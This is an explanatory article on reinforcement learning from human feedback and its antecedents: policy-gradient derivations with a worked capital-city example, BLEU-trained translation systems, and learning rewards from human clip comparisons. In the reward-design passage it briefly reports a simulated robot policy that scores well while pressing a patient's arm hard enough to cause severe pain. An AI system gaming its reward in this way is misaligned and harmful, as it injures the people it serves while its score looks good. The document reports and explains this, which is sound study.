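# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a four-part setup: task, language-model agent, reward function and learning algorithm

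## The four parts of the setup

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its answers. The model answers a prompt, a function fitted to human judgements scores the answer, and a training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI used the method to make InstructGPT, a 2022 version of GPT-3 that follows written instructions, and later ChatGPT. RLHF combines language modelling with reinforcement learning and takes some of its terms from each.

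### What a language model learns from web text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given any stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every word that could follow. After "So long and thanks for", the word "all" might get a probability of 0.44. To generate text, a program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, where "the" might now get 0.77. Strictly speaking, the model predicts tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. English tokens mostly coincide with words, but one twelve-word German title comes to 27 tokens.

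A neural network computes the probabilities using its weights, the numbers inside the network. Pretraining sets these weights by going through an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusting them slightly at each position to raise the probability of the token that came next. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was pretrained on over 15 trillion tokens. A model also picks up a good deal of knowledge by learning to predict text. For example, a model that assigns a high probability to "2" after "The square root of 4 is" has learned some arithmetic.

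A model that continues a question plausibly will often answer it, because answers tend to follow questions on the web. Jurafsky and Martin explain the success of plain prompting this way. But other kinds of text follow questions too, so a plausible continuation isn't always an answer. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reports an example from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might well produce "Please explain climate change to a six-year old" and further requests of the same kind. This is a reasonable prediction, since web pages do contain lists of similar requests, but it doesn't help the person who asked.

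*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an objective mismatch, because training rewards the model for matching the statistics of text, while the user wants it to carry out a task. A model that predicts web pages better is not automatically a better assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, opens with the same point.

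One remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which changes the training text. People write good responses to a collection of prompts, and the model continues training on these examples, still predicting one token at a time. It learns to imitate the responses but is never told what makes them good. Chaudhari and colleagues contrast this with RLHF, which tries to recover the standard behind people's judgements and then trains the model to meet it. RLHF assumes that this standard can be expressed as a number for each response and that a machine-learning model can approximate that number. They give the example of humour, since nobody can write down a formula for a funny answer, but most people can say which of two answers is funnier. Developers usually apply SFT before RLHF.

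### The reinforcement learning loop and its four parts here

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from scores instead of examples. The agent starts in some state, takes an action, receives a number called the reward and moves to a new state, and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, generally a probability for each action in each state. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the loop with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the aim is to hold 70°F. The policy starts out random, so the temperature swings wildly. Over many trials, turning the heater on in a cold room brings more reward than turning it off, so training raises the probability of turning it on when the room is cold.

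A language model fits easily into this loop because it is already a policy, which turns a text into probabilities for what to write next. It serves as the agent, and the other three parts of the setup have to be supplied separately. The task determines what the model has to respond to and what happens after it responds. In basic RLHF, a prompt is drawn from a collection, and the episode ends once the model has answered. The agent produces the responses, drawing on everything it learned before. The reward function sets the standard by giving each response a numerical score, and the learning algorithm uses these scores to adjust the model's weights.

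Write x for a prompt, D for the collection it comes from, y for a whole response, π for the policy and r(x, y) for the reward. The quantity to maximise is then

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ], with x ∼ D and y ∼ π(· | x),

where E stands for the average: draw prompts from the task, let the policy respond, and average the scores.

As a toy example, suppose D holds one prompt, "What is the capital of Australia?", and the model can give only three responses. Response A is "Sydney.", with probability 0.5 and reward 0. Response B is "Canberra.", with probability 0.3 and reward 1. Response C is "Canberra?", which is right but hesitant, with probability 0.2 and reward 0.5. The average reward is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4. If training changes the policy's probabilities for A, B and C to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the average rises to 0.7, while the reward for each response stays the same. The highest possible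 average is 1, which the policy reaches by always answering B.

The formula for J includes the task, the policy and the reward function. It leaves out the learning algorithm because J defines the quantity to increase without specifying how to increase it. With only three possible responses, one could calculate the best change to the policy directly. A real model can produce too many responses to list, so the algorithm has to estimate a good change from the few it samples.

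### One action or three

So far a response has counted as a single action. The state is the prompt, the action is the complete text "Canberra.", the reward is 1, and the episode ends. Problems with one action per episode are called bandit problems, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, where each pull of the lever is a complete game. If the prompt varies from round to round, the problem is a contextual bandit.

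The model does not really produce "Canberra." in one go, however. It produces a word, a full stop and an invisible marker that ends the text, which makes three tokens. The other standard description counts each of these as an action, with the text so far as the state. This makes the process a Markov decision process (MDP), the formal version of the loop above, in which what happens next depends only on the present state and action. *From r to Q* (2024) and Chaudhari and colleagues both set it out in this form. Here is response B again:

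| Step | State | Action | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the prompt | "Canberra" | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | the prompt, then "Canberra" | "." | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | the prompt, then "Canberra." | end marker | 1 | 1 |

The probabilities multiply to 0.3 and the rewards add up to 1, exactly the figures for B as a single action. (Response C shares the first step and then takes the question mark, with probability 0.4, which gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.)

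*Back to Basics* (2024) argues that the token-level description adds nothing that RLHF needs. The reward model scores only the finished text, and the next state is always the old text with the new token on the end, so the MDP reduces to a bandit problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) considers these deterministic transitions the main attraction of the bandit view, because they leave no hidden rules of the environment to explore.

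The token-level view does offer a way to judge unfinished answers. Before the first token, the average reward to come is 0.4. Once the model has written "Canberra", it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and after the full stop it is 1. The first word accounts for most of this increase, which the bandit description cannot represent. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) goes further and gives each token its own reward. According to the survey, this approach also has some promise, because a reward learned at the level of steps can credit the steps that recur in preferred answers instead of assigning all the credit to the last one.

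In practice, people mix the two descriptions. Ouyang and colleagues call their environment a bandit environment, but they also subtract a small penalty at each token for drifting from the starting model. Their learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), treats each token as an action. The two descriptions are compatible because they describe the same process.

### How this departs from textbook reinforcement learning

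Of the differences Lambert lists between RLHF and the standard setup, the starting point may matter most. A thermostat can start by acting at random because it has only two actions. A language model chooses from a whole vocabulary of tokens at each step, about 32,000 in the early LLaMA models that Chaudhari and colleagues cite. A random policy would produce the three tokens of "Canberra." about once in 33 trillion attempts, and until then it would have no good answer to learn from. The pretrained model produces them three times in ten. Starting from a pretrained model is also why RLHF can need little compute and data compared with pretraining. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that its procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining, and suggests that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

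The reward also differs from that in a textbook problem, where it is given, like the score in a game. In RLHF the designer has to build it, normally by training a second neural network, the reward model, to predict which responses people prefer. This gives the designer freedom but adds a way to fail, because a learned score can be wrong. Chaudhari and colleagues add that the people who judge the finished language model may not be the people whose judgements trained the reward model, so the language model may face one standard in training and another in use.

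Basic RLHF mostly lacks state transitions, in which an action affects later states, as when a thermostat's choice to heat a room now affects how warm the room is later. A language model's answer has no influence on the next prompt, which is drawn from the collection. (The token-level description does have transitions, but each one only adds a token to the text.) A bad answer therefore lowers its own reward but no later ones. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) calls this a "degenerate" MDP and contrasts it with tasks such as browsing the web, where each action changes the model's next input.

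The reward also comes once, at the end of the answer. A 300-token answer gets a single number, with no indication of which sentences raised or lowered it.

Textbook setups usually also discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay. RLHF normally sets γ to 1, because discounting would heavily and unintentionally penalize long answers. With γ = 0.9, the reward for "Canberra." in the example would be worth 0.81 at the first token, as it arrives two steps later, while the reward for an equally good answer of a hundred tokens would be worth about 0.00003. With γ at 1, the token-level sum equals the response-level reward. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) cites the lack of discounting, together with the absence of any further action after the response, as what makes RLHF a contextual bandit problem.

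### Where one part ends and the next begins

The division into four parts is a convention, and the standard textbook divides the setup differently. In their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto use two parts, the agent and the environment. Anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment. This always includes the computation of reward, even if it physically happens inside a robot, because it defines the task. Ouyang and colleagues follow this usage, and their environment presents a customer's prompt, takes the response, produces the reward and ends the episode. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) goes further and identifies the environment with the evaluator.

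Separating the task from the reward function departs from that usage, but developers can choose the two separately. They can replace the scorer without changing the prompts, or the reverse, and there is no reason to expect the two changes to have the same result.

Moving the boundary between agent and environment can also change basic quantities of the theory, not just the labels. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that one problem often has several formulations, depending on whether some processing step counts as part of the agent or of the environment, and that these quantities differ between formulations. The two descriptions of "Canberra." are an example. If the whole response is the action, the loop that generates it token by token is part of the agent. If each token is an action, adding it to the text is part of the environment. The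 half-finished answer has a value of 0.8 only in this second formulation.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*, change the division between the parts the most. They treat the language model as policy, transition function and reward function at once. It can serve as the transition function because it generates whole episodes without outside help. The reward for a token is the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives it. In the example, "Sydney." scores −0.69 and "Canberra." −1.20, so the wrong answer gets the higher reward from the untrained model. Human comparisons then correct the reward and the policy in the same step, because both are now the same weights, and there is no separate reward model to train.

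Besides efficiency, Xu and colleagues wanted the model's responses to reflect differences in people's preferences. The objective J is highest when the model always gives the highest-scoring response, which suits questions about capital cities better than questions of taste. They tested their method on one prompt with two possible one-token responses. The pretrained model gave these responses probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23, while the simulated population preferred them two-thirds to one-third. Ordinary RLHF made the model give the majority's response almost every time. Strengthening the penalty for departing from the pretrained model could at best keep the minority's response near its original probability of 0.23. Their method matched the population's proportions. The test was very small, and they left systems of practical size to later work.

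## Translation systems trained on BLEU: learning from a score that cannot be differentiated

Machine translation researchers met a version of the objective mismatch several years before InstructGPT. They trained systems to predict the next word of a human translation, but compared the finished systems by BLEU, which scores a whole translation by counting the words that overlap with a human one. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained systems on BLEU itself. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, tried the same idea on a far larger system, using a close relative of BLEU. These scores have no useful gradient, so both groups used reinforcement learning, with a formula that also underlies RLHF.

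### A score made of counts

To compute BLEU, a program takes every run of one, two, three and four words in a translation and counts how many also occur in a person's reference translation. If p₁ to p₄ are the matching fractions for the four lengths, then

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where BP is a penalty factor, below 1 for translations shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and a system writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney". Five of the six single words match, four of the five pairs, three of the four triples and two of the three runs of four. The fractions multiply to 1/3, so BLEU is 0.76. The correct sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" scores only 0.56, because the new word order breaks up many of the longer runs. (Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set and multiply it by 100.)

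Ranzato and colleagues raised two objections to next-word training. First, it scores one word at a time, although BLEU is computed on the whole translation. Second, the network always continues the human translator's words during training but has to continue its own in use, so early mistakes lead to later ones. They call this second problem exposure bias. Reinforcement learning addresses both problems by training the model on translations it has produced itself and scoring the complete text.

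The four parts are easy to pick out in both systems:

| Part | Ranzato and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Translate a subtitle from a recorded talk (German–English) | Translate a sentence from English into French or German |
| Agent | A small recurrent network, first trained on about 153,000 sentence pairs | A network with 8 encoder and 8 decoder layers, first trained on 36 million pairs for French and 5 million for German |
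| Reward function | BLEU | GLEU, a variant of BLEU for single sentences |
| Learning algorithm | REINFORCE, phased in after next-word training | Policy gradient with 15 samples per sentence, plus some next-word training |

The task and the reward function depend on each other more closely here than in RLHF. BLEU requires a reference translation for every source sentence, so the developers could train only on sentences that somebody had already translated. In RLHF, a reward model can score an answer to a prompt that nobody has answered before.

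### Where backpropagation stops

Developers train a neural network by following a gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the objective changes as that weight changes. Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule backward from the final score through each step of the calculation, so every step's output must vary smoothly with its input. In a translation system, the weights determine a raw score, called a logit, for each word in the vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities with which the program draws each word, and BLEU scores the finished translation. Neither the drawn words nor the BLEU score varies smoothly with its input, so backpropagation cannot pass through those two steps.

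One obstacle to differentiation is the score. Replacing "Sydney" with "Canberra" in the example raises BLEU from 0.76 to 1 in a single jump, and no word slightly closer to "Canberra" would raise it a little. A person's verdict is even harder to differentiate because it has no formula.

The other is the draw. If the probability of "Canberra" rises from 0.500 to 0.501, the program will almost always draw the same word as before. The derivative of the drawn word with respect to the probability is therefore zero except at the rare points where the output jumps to a different word.

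In RLHF, the only obstacle to backpropagating from the score to the language model is the sampling of tokens. The reward model is a neural network that converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and computes a smooth function of those vectors, so backpropagation can calculate how the score would change if a vector changed slightly. But the language model passes the reward model discrete tokens, which cannot change by small amounts.

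The average reward J is still a smooth function of the weights. In the example with the three answers about Australia's capital, moving 0.01 of probability from response A to response B raises J by 0.01. So the gradient exists, and the difficulty is calculating it without listing every possible response.

### Deriving the policy gradient

Take a single prompt, and write p(y) for the policy's probability of response y and r(y) for its reward. The average reward is

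J = Σ p(y) r(y),

with the sum running over all possible responses. Changing the weights changes how often the model gives a response, but not what that response earns. The gradient therefore acts only on p:

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇p(y).

Sampling could estimate this sum if it were an average, meaning that each term carried a factor p(y), but that factor has gone. The rule for differentiating a logarithm brings it back. Since ∇ log p(y) = ∇p(y) / p(y), it follows that

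∇p(y) = p(y) ∇ log p(y),

and substituting this gives

∇J = Σ p(y) r(y) ∇ log p(y) = E[ r(y) ∇ log p(y) ].

The right-hand side is an average over responses that the policy produces. We can estimate it by sampling one response from the model, scoring it, and multiplying the score by ∇ log p(y). This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, which are differentiable with respect to the network's parameters. Backpropagation can therefore compute ∇ log p(y), and the reward is only a number that multiplies it.

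Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, and it belongs to a family called policy gradient methods. *REAL* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to models that grade text, states the derivation's one assumption, that the reward does not depend explicitly on the policy's weights. The formula does not contain the reward's derivative, so it works for both BLEU and human feedback, as Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) point out in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two more examples of such rewards, unit tests for code and checkers for mathematical answers.

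Ranzato and colleagues also show that REINFORCE is close to ordinary language-model training. For each word the model draws, the gradient has the same form as in next-word prediction, with the drawn word as the target. REINFORCE thus trains the model on its own output, giving more weight to output that scored well.

### One sample at a time

The three answers make it possible to check all this by hand. "Sydney." (A), "Canberra." (B) and "Canberra?" (C) have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 0.5, so the average reward is 0.4. Give each response a logit ℓ, with probabilities p_i = exp(ℓ_i) / Σ exp(ℓ_j). The derivative of log p(y) is then 1 − p_i for the logit of the sampled response and −p_i for each of the others. Averaging over all three responses gives the exact gradient:

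∂J/∂ℓ_i = p_i (r_i − J), which is (−0.20, 0.18, 0.02) for A, B and C.

Even C's logit should rise a little, because its reward of 0.5 is above the average. Adding these numbers to the logits changes the probabilities to about 0.42, 0.37 and 0.21 and raises the average reward from 0.40 to 0.47.

A real system computes its estimate from only the response it sampled. The table gives the estimate from each possible sample, first using the raw reward and then using the reward minus 0.4.

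| Sampled response | Probability | Estimate from the raw reward | Estimate after subtracting 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.20, 0.12, 0.08) |
| B | 0.3 | (−0.50, 0.70, −0.20) | (−0.30, 0.42, −0.12) |
| C | 0.2 | (−0.25, −0.15, 0.40) | (−0.05, −0.03, 0.08) |
| Average | | (−0.20, 0.18, 0.02) | (−0.20, 0.18, 0.02) |

Both columns average to the exact gradient, but single estimates from the raw reward are poor. Half the time the model outputs "Sydney." and learns nothing from it, because its reward is 0. When the model outputs "Canberra?", the update lowers the logit of the best answer.

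The number subtracted from the reward is a baseline, and the difference r(y) − b is the advantage, a measure of how much better the response turned out than expected. Subtracting a baseline b leaves the average estimate unchanged because

E[ b ∇ log p(y) ] = b Σ ∇p(y) = b ∇(Σ p(y)) = b ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes cancel. The spread of the estimates does change. For B's logit, the variance with the raw reward is

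0.3 × 0.70² + 0.2 × 0.15² − 0.18² ≈ 0.119,

and with the baseline it is

0.5 × 0.12² + 0.3 × 0.42² + 0.2 × 0.03² − 0.18² ≈ 0.028.

The model would need about four times as many samples without the baseline to estimate this component equally well.

Nobody knows the true average reward in a real system, so developers have to estimate the baseline. Ranzato and colleagues trained a small linear model to predict the final reward from the network's internal state at each word. Wu and colleagues generated 15 translations of the same sentence and subtracted their mean score from the score of each. Later methods leave each sample out of its own average. Kiegeland and Kreutzer measured the effect of a baseline when they adapted a translation model to a new domain, subtitles of talks. Plain policy-gradient training raised the model's score from 20.35 to 22.62 BLEU. Subtracting a running average of past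 rewards raised it to 24.53 from the same starting point.

### What training on BLEU achieved

Ranzato and colleagues could not get REINFORCE to work from random weights, so they first trained the network on next-word prediction, then applied REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each sentence. They gradually moved the starting point back until REINFORCE covered the whole sentence. This procedure, called MIXER, raised BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73 in translation and from 27.8 to 29.16 in image captioning.

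Their third task was writing headlines for news articles, where they tried two reward functions and kept the other parts the same. ROUGE-2 measures how many of the reference's word pairs appear in the output. Compared with the model without reinforcement learning, training on ROUGE-2 raised ROUGE-2 from 13.01 to 16.22 but lowered BLEU from 8.16 to 5.80. The drop is surprising because both metrics count overlapping words. Training on BLEU instead raised BLEU to 9.32.

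A later objection was that the reward might hardly matter. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) argues that a pretrained translation model puts most of its probability on a few words, so it rarely samples better alternatives it could learn from. Kiegeland and Kreutzer report that in that paper's experiments, a constant reward of 1 for every translation improved BLEU about as much as real scores did. A constant reward gives an expected gradient of zero, but without a baseline, each update still raises the probability of whatever the model has just sampled, and over a finite run these updates need not cancel out.

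Kiegeland and Kreutzer repeated the test on their new-domain task. The constant reward left BLEU unchanged at 20.35, while real scores gave the gains above. When they used data the model had already been trained on, all the gains were small. This may explain the earlier result, since the model had little left to learn from any reward. Their evidence makes it hard to argue that the reward is irrelevant. The concern about sampling is stronger, because a policy gradient can only reinforce responses that the model produces.

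### Other ways past the sampling step

Because drawing a token stops backpropagation, one remedy is to pass on a blend of token vectors instead, weighted by their probabilities, which changes smoothly with the network's weights. Ranzato and colleagues tried feeding their network a blend of its most likely words. This scored 17.77 BLEU in translation, practically the same as standard next-word training, but the comparison is not clean because this version still trained on next-word prediction and not on BLEU. *Alleviate Exposure Bias in Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2021) later reported gains from a blend of similar words.

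Blends are a problem because they aren't text. Suppose a reward model gave a score of 0.9 to a blend of 50% "Sydney.", 30% "Canberra." and 20% "Canberra?". Training would then favour keeping these proportions, although sampling real answers from them would still give an average reward of 0.4.

Gumbel-softmax reduces this problem. It adds random noise to the logits and uses a temperature setting to control how closely the blend resembles a single token. Lowering the temperature brings the gradient closer to the right one on average but makes it noisier, according to *Beyond ReinMax* (2026). The straight-through method scores the real token but differentiates as if the blend had been scored, so the gradient doesn't exactly match the calculation that produced the score. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy gradient leads to a locally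 optimal solution given enough data and computing power, but that straight-through estimates have no such guarantee.

Several recent projects nevertheless send gradients through the reward model. In *GRADE*, Nel (2026) combined Gumbel-softmax with the straight-through method to train a 4-billion-weight model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A classifier trained on 5,000 reviews supplied the reward. After 250 training steps, the average reward on new prompts was 0.763, against 0.617 for REINFORCE and 0.510 for PPO, and the gradients varied much less. This was one short task, and the same classifier supplied the training reward and the final scores. The model had also moved much further from its starting point than the one trained with REINFORCE, so some of the higher score may have come from changes that made the writing worse. No human readers assessed the writing. The method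 also requires the model and the classifier to share a vocabulary, needs memory for the blends, and can't use a unit test or a person's verdict as the reward.

Training through a differentiable reward model has had clearer success in speech synthesis, though it was less effective at controlling sound quality. Gao, Du and Zhang (2025), in *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*, used a language model whose tokens stand for short pieces of sound. They trained it by backpropagating through a reward model that predicts the original text from these tokens. The error rate fell from 1.56% to 0.78% in Chinese and from 2.75% to 1.89% in English. They then tried to lower the sound quality, which listeners rate from 1 to 5, to a target rating of 2. The reward model's estimate fell from 3.82 to 2.20, but a separate program rated the finished audio 3.77, barely below the original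 3.84. Later stages of the system had cleaned up the noisy tokens.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, keep the policy gradient and use the reward model's gradient only to divide each update among tokens. They start from GRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt and gives every token in an answer the same advantage. They then give a larger share of the update to the tokens that matter most to the score, according to the reward model's gradient. The shares average to 1, so the sampled reward still determines whether an answer becomes more or less likely. With a 14-billion-weight base model, the win rate on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of answers to general instructions, rose from 37.4% with GRPO to 49.6%. Shuffling the shares among the tokens reduced it to 32.6%, so the gain depended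 on matching them to the right tokens. For the version already trained to follow instructions, the improvement was under one percentage point, less than the variation between runs.

These gradients are not fully reliable either. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), which uses them to choose words as a model generates text, warns that they can be noisy or inconsistent in meaning from token to token.

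A simpler method is to generate several responses, keep the one with the highest reward and train the model to imitate it. This needs no gradient from the reward and no baseline. With two samples per prompt in the capital-city example, the better of the two is B with probability 0.51, C with 0.24 and A with 0.25. A model that imitated these selections perfectly would raise its average reward from 0.4 to 0.63, but a quarter of its training examples would still be "Sydney.", because both samples were wrong. Using eight samples reduces that share to 0.4% but discards seven of every eight responses. The method also ignores how bad the rejected responses were. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes applying the same selection without any training, by having a reward model choose among several answers before the user sees one.

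Supervised learning on demonstrations requires no sampling or scoring, and it can be the best choice when good demonstrations exist. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's new-domain experiment, it reached 29.38 BLEU, compared with 24.53 for the policy gradient with a baseline. A reference translation provides a target for every position, whereas a score is one number for the whole sentence. However, somebody has to write the demonstrations, and the model never trains on its own output.

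Demonstrations don't always work better. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared training a model to imitate reference answers to 5,000 prompts with using the same answers to compute a BLEU reward. Averaged over four tests of instruction following, the BLEU reward scored higher than imitation with a Qwen model of 7 billion weights (44.6 against 40.0) and slightly lower with a Llama model of 8 billion (32.2 against 33.2).

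### Higher BLEU, the same human ratings

Wu and colleagues had a strong system before they applied reinforcement learning, so they could test whether a higher BLEU score meant a better translation. Reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 38.95 to 39.92 for single English–French models but lowered it slightly for English–German, from 24.67 to 24.60. They then combined eight English–French models and asked people fluent in both languages to rate 500 translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

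| English–French system | BLEU | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

The neural system had higher BLEU and higher ratings than the phrase-based one, but training it directly on BLEU raised only BLEU. Wu and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the sample was small, a gain of 0.81 BLEU might be too slight for people to notice, and BLEU might not match what readers value. The ratings aren't enough to tell these reasons apart, and a difference of 0.02 in the ratings isn't evidence that the translations became worse. But the doubt led the group to leave reinforcement learning out of its experiments on Google's production data.

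The score went up, so the learning algorithm had worked, which suggested changing the reward function. BLEU does track human judgement to some extent. Chang and colleagues found that, with five reference answers, it agreed with people's choices between two chatbot answers 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion weights. But its agreement depended heavily on the references. With a single reference from a very weak model, it fell to 60.9%, below the 65.1% they got by always choosing the longer answer.

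The policy gradient can use any numerical score, so the score can come directly from readers, who don't need a reference translation to judge whether a translation is good. Kiegeland and Kreutzer trace attempts to train translation systems this way back to 2016 and 2017, although at least one of these simulated the human feedback. The main obstacle is the number of ratings needed. Wu and colleagues ran 400,000 steps of reinforcement learning on English–French, with 15 sampled translations for each sentence. Even at one sentence per step, people would have had to rate six million translations. A reward model makes the approach practical because it can learn from far fewer judgements.

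## Atari games and simulated robots: a reward function learned from human comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that a few hours of human judgements could replace a hand-written reward function. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the agent used those predictions as its reward.

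### Behaviour that people can judge but not specify

To train a robot to scramble an egg, somebody would have to compute the reward from the robot's sensor data, and a rough approximation often leads to behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Demonstrations don't help if the robot's body is too different from a human's for a person to control. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) add in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that people find it hard to judge a single movement of such a robot, but can judge the outcome of a sequence of movements.

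The group's best-known example is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip, which multiplied the robot's backward roll by a factor that depended on its height and other quantities. The robot trained with this function did flip, but less elegantly than one trained on human comparisons.

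Writing a reward has since become easier. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that reward code from language models typically far surpasses human-written code, though the resulting behaviour can still be bad. One policy that scored well at scratching a simulated patient's itch pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Judging behaviour from video also has limits, because viewers can't see force. When two of the researchers rated how well robots had completed their tasks, their ratings correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 for simple object handling but only 0.36 for care tasks like scratching.

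These agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so having people score all of it was as impractical as having them rate every sampled translation. Each Atari agent trained for 50 million time steps, which is over 900 hours of play at 15 steps per second. For each game, people compared 5,500 pairs of clips, which amount to about half a percent of that play.

### The four parts

| Part | Simulated robots | Atari |
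|---|---|---|
| Task | Eight problems in a physics simulator, such as running or balancing a pole | Seven games with the score blacked out |
| Agent | A network with random starting weights that moves the joints | A network with random starting weights that sees the screen and picks the controls |
| Reward function | A small network fitted to 700 human comparisons | An image-processing network fitted to 5,500 human comparisons |
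| Learning algorithm | Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) | Advantage actor-critic (A2C) |

In these tasks, unlike in basic RLHF, an action affects the situations the agent faces later. A robot that leans too far, for example, soon falls. The task can also reveal part of the reward. If an episode ends whenever the robot falls, the agent gets a hint that falling is bad. Christiano and colleagues therefore removed such endings, so that only the human feedback defined the goal.

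Both learning algorithms are policy gradient methods. A2C subtracts a learned baseline, and TRPO limits how far each update can change the policy. The group preferred these methods because the reward function would keep changing during training, and policy gradients had worked with changing reward functions before.

### Acting, comparing and refitting

Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts in the simulator while the learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the predicted reward. A program cuts clips of one to two seconds from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them in pairs to a person for comparison. The reward predictor keeps training on these comparisons, and the agent always uses the predictor's latest version.

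The judges were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They were told to choose the clip "in which better things happen", with a sentence or two on what counted as better. For Hopper, the robot's centre should move to the right, and if two clips were equal on that, the one with the higher centre was better. Atari judges first played the game for five minutes. Judges could also answer "tie", which counted as half a vote for each clip, or "can't tell", which removed the pair from the data. They took three to five seconds per answer on average.

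The predictor was an ensemble of three networks, each trained on a different random resample of the comparisons, and the reward was the average of their outputs. The program chose the pairs on which the networks' predictions differed most and asked people to compare them. This was meant to reduce the number of comparisons needed, but on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

### From choices to rewards

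The predictor gives a reward to every time step. Write R₁ and R₂ for the sums of these rewards over two clips. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons, turns them into a probability that a person prefers clip 1:

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

Equal sums give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Chess ratings work the same way, and a gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

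Training minimises −log of the probability the predictor gave to the person's choice. Suppose the predicted rewards for one clip sum to 1 more than those for the other. If the person picks that clip, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31, and the update widens the gap with a strength of 0.27. If the person picks the other clip, the loss is 1.31, and the update narrows the gap with a strength of 0.73. The two updates balance when people choose the higher clip 73% of the time, so how often people disagree determines how large the gap becomes.

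Only the difference R₁ − R₂ appears in the formula. Take the three answers about Australia's capital, with rewards 0, 1 and 0.5 for A, B and C. The model predicts that people prefer B to A 73% of the time, and B to C 62% of the time. Rewards of 10, 11 and 10.5 lead to exactly the same predictions, so no number of comparisons can tell the two sets apart. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, state this as a general property: the data fix the scores only up to a constant shift. Christiano and colleagues simply moved the average to zero. (In a game that can end early, adding a constant to every step would matter, because it would reward or punish staying alive. They had removed early endings.)

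The formula implies that mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap grows, but tired contractors sometimes misclick even when the gap is large, so the group assumed that 10% of answers were random. This changes the probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05, which stays between 5% and 95%. With a gap of 10, one careless answer would add 10 to the loss without the correction and adds 3 with it. Half of all random answers are right by chance, so the assumption implies a 5% error rate. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports error rates between 5% and 10% in follow-up experiments.

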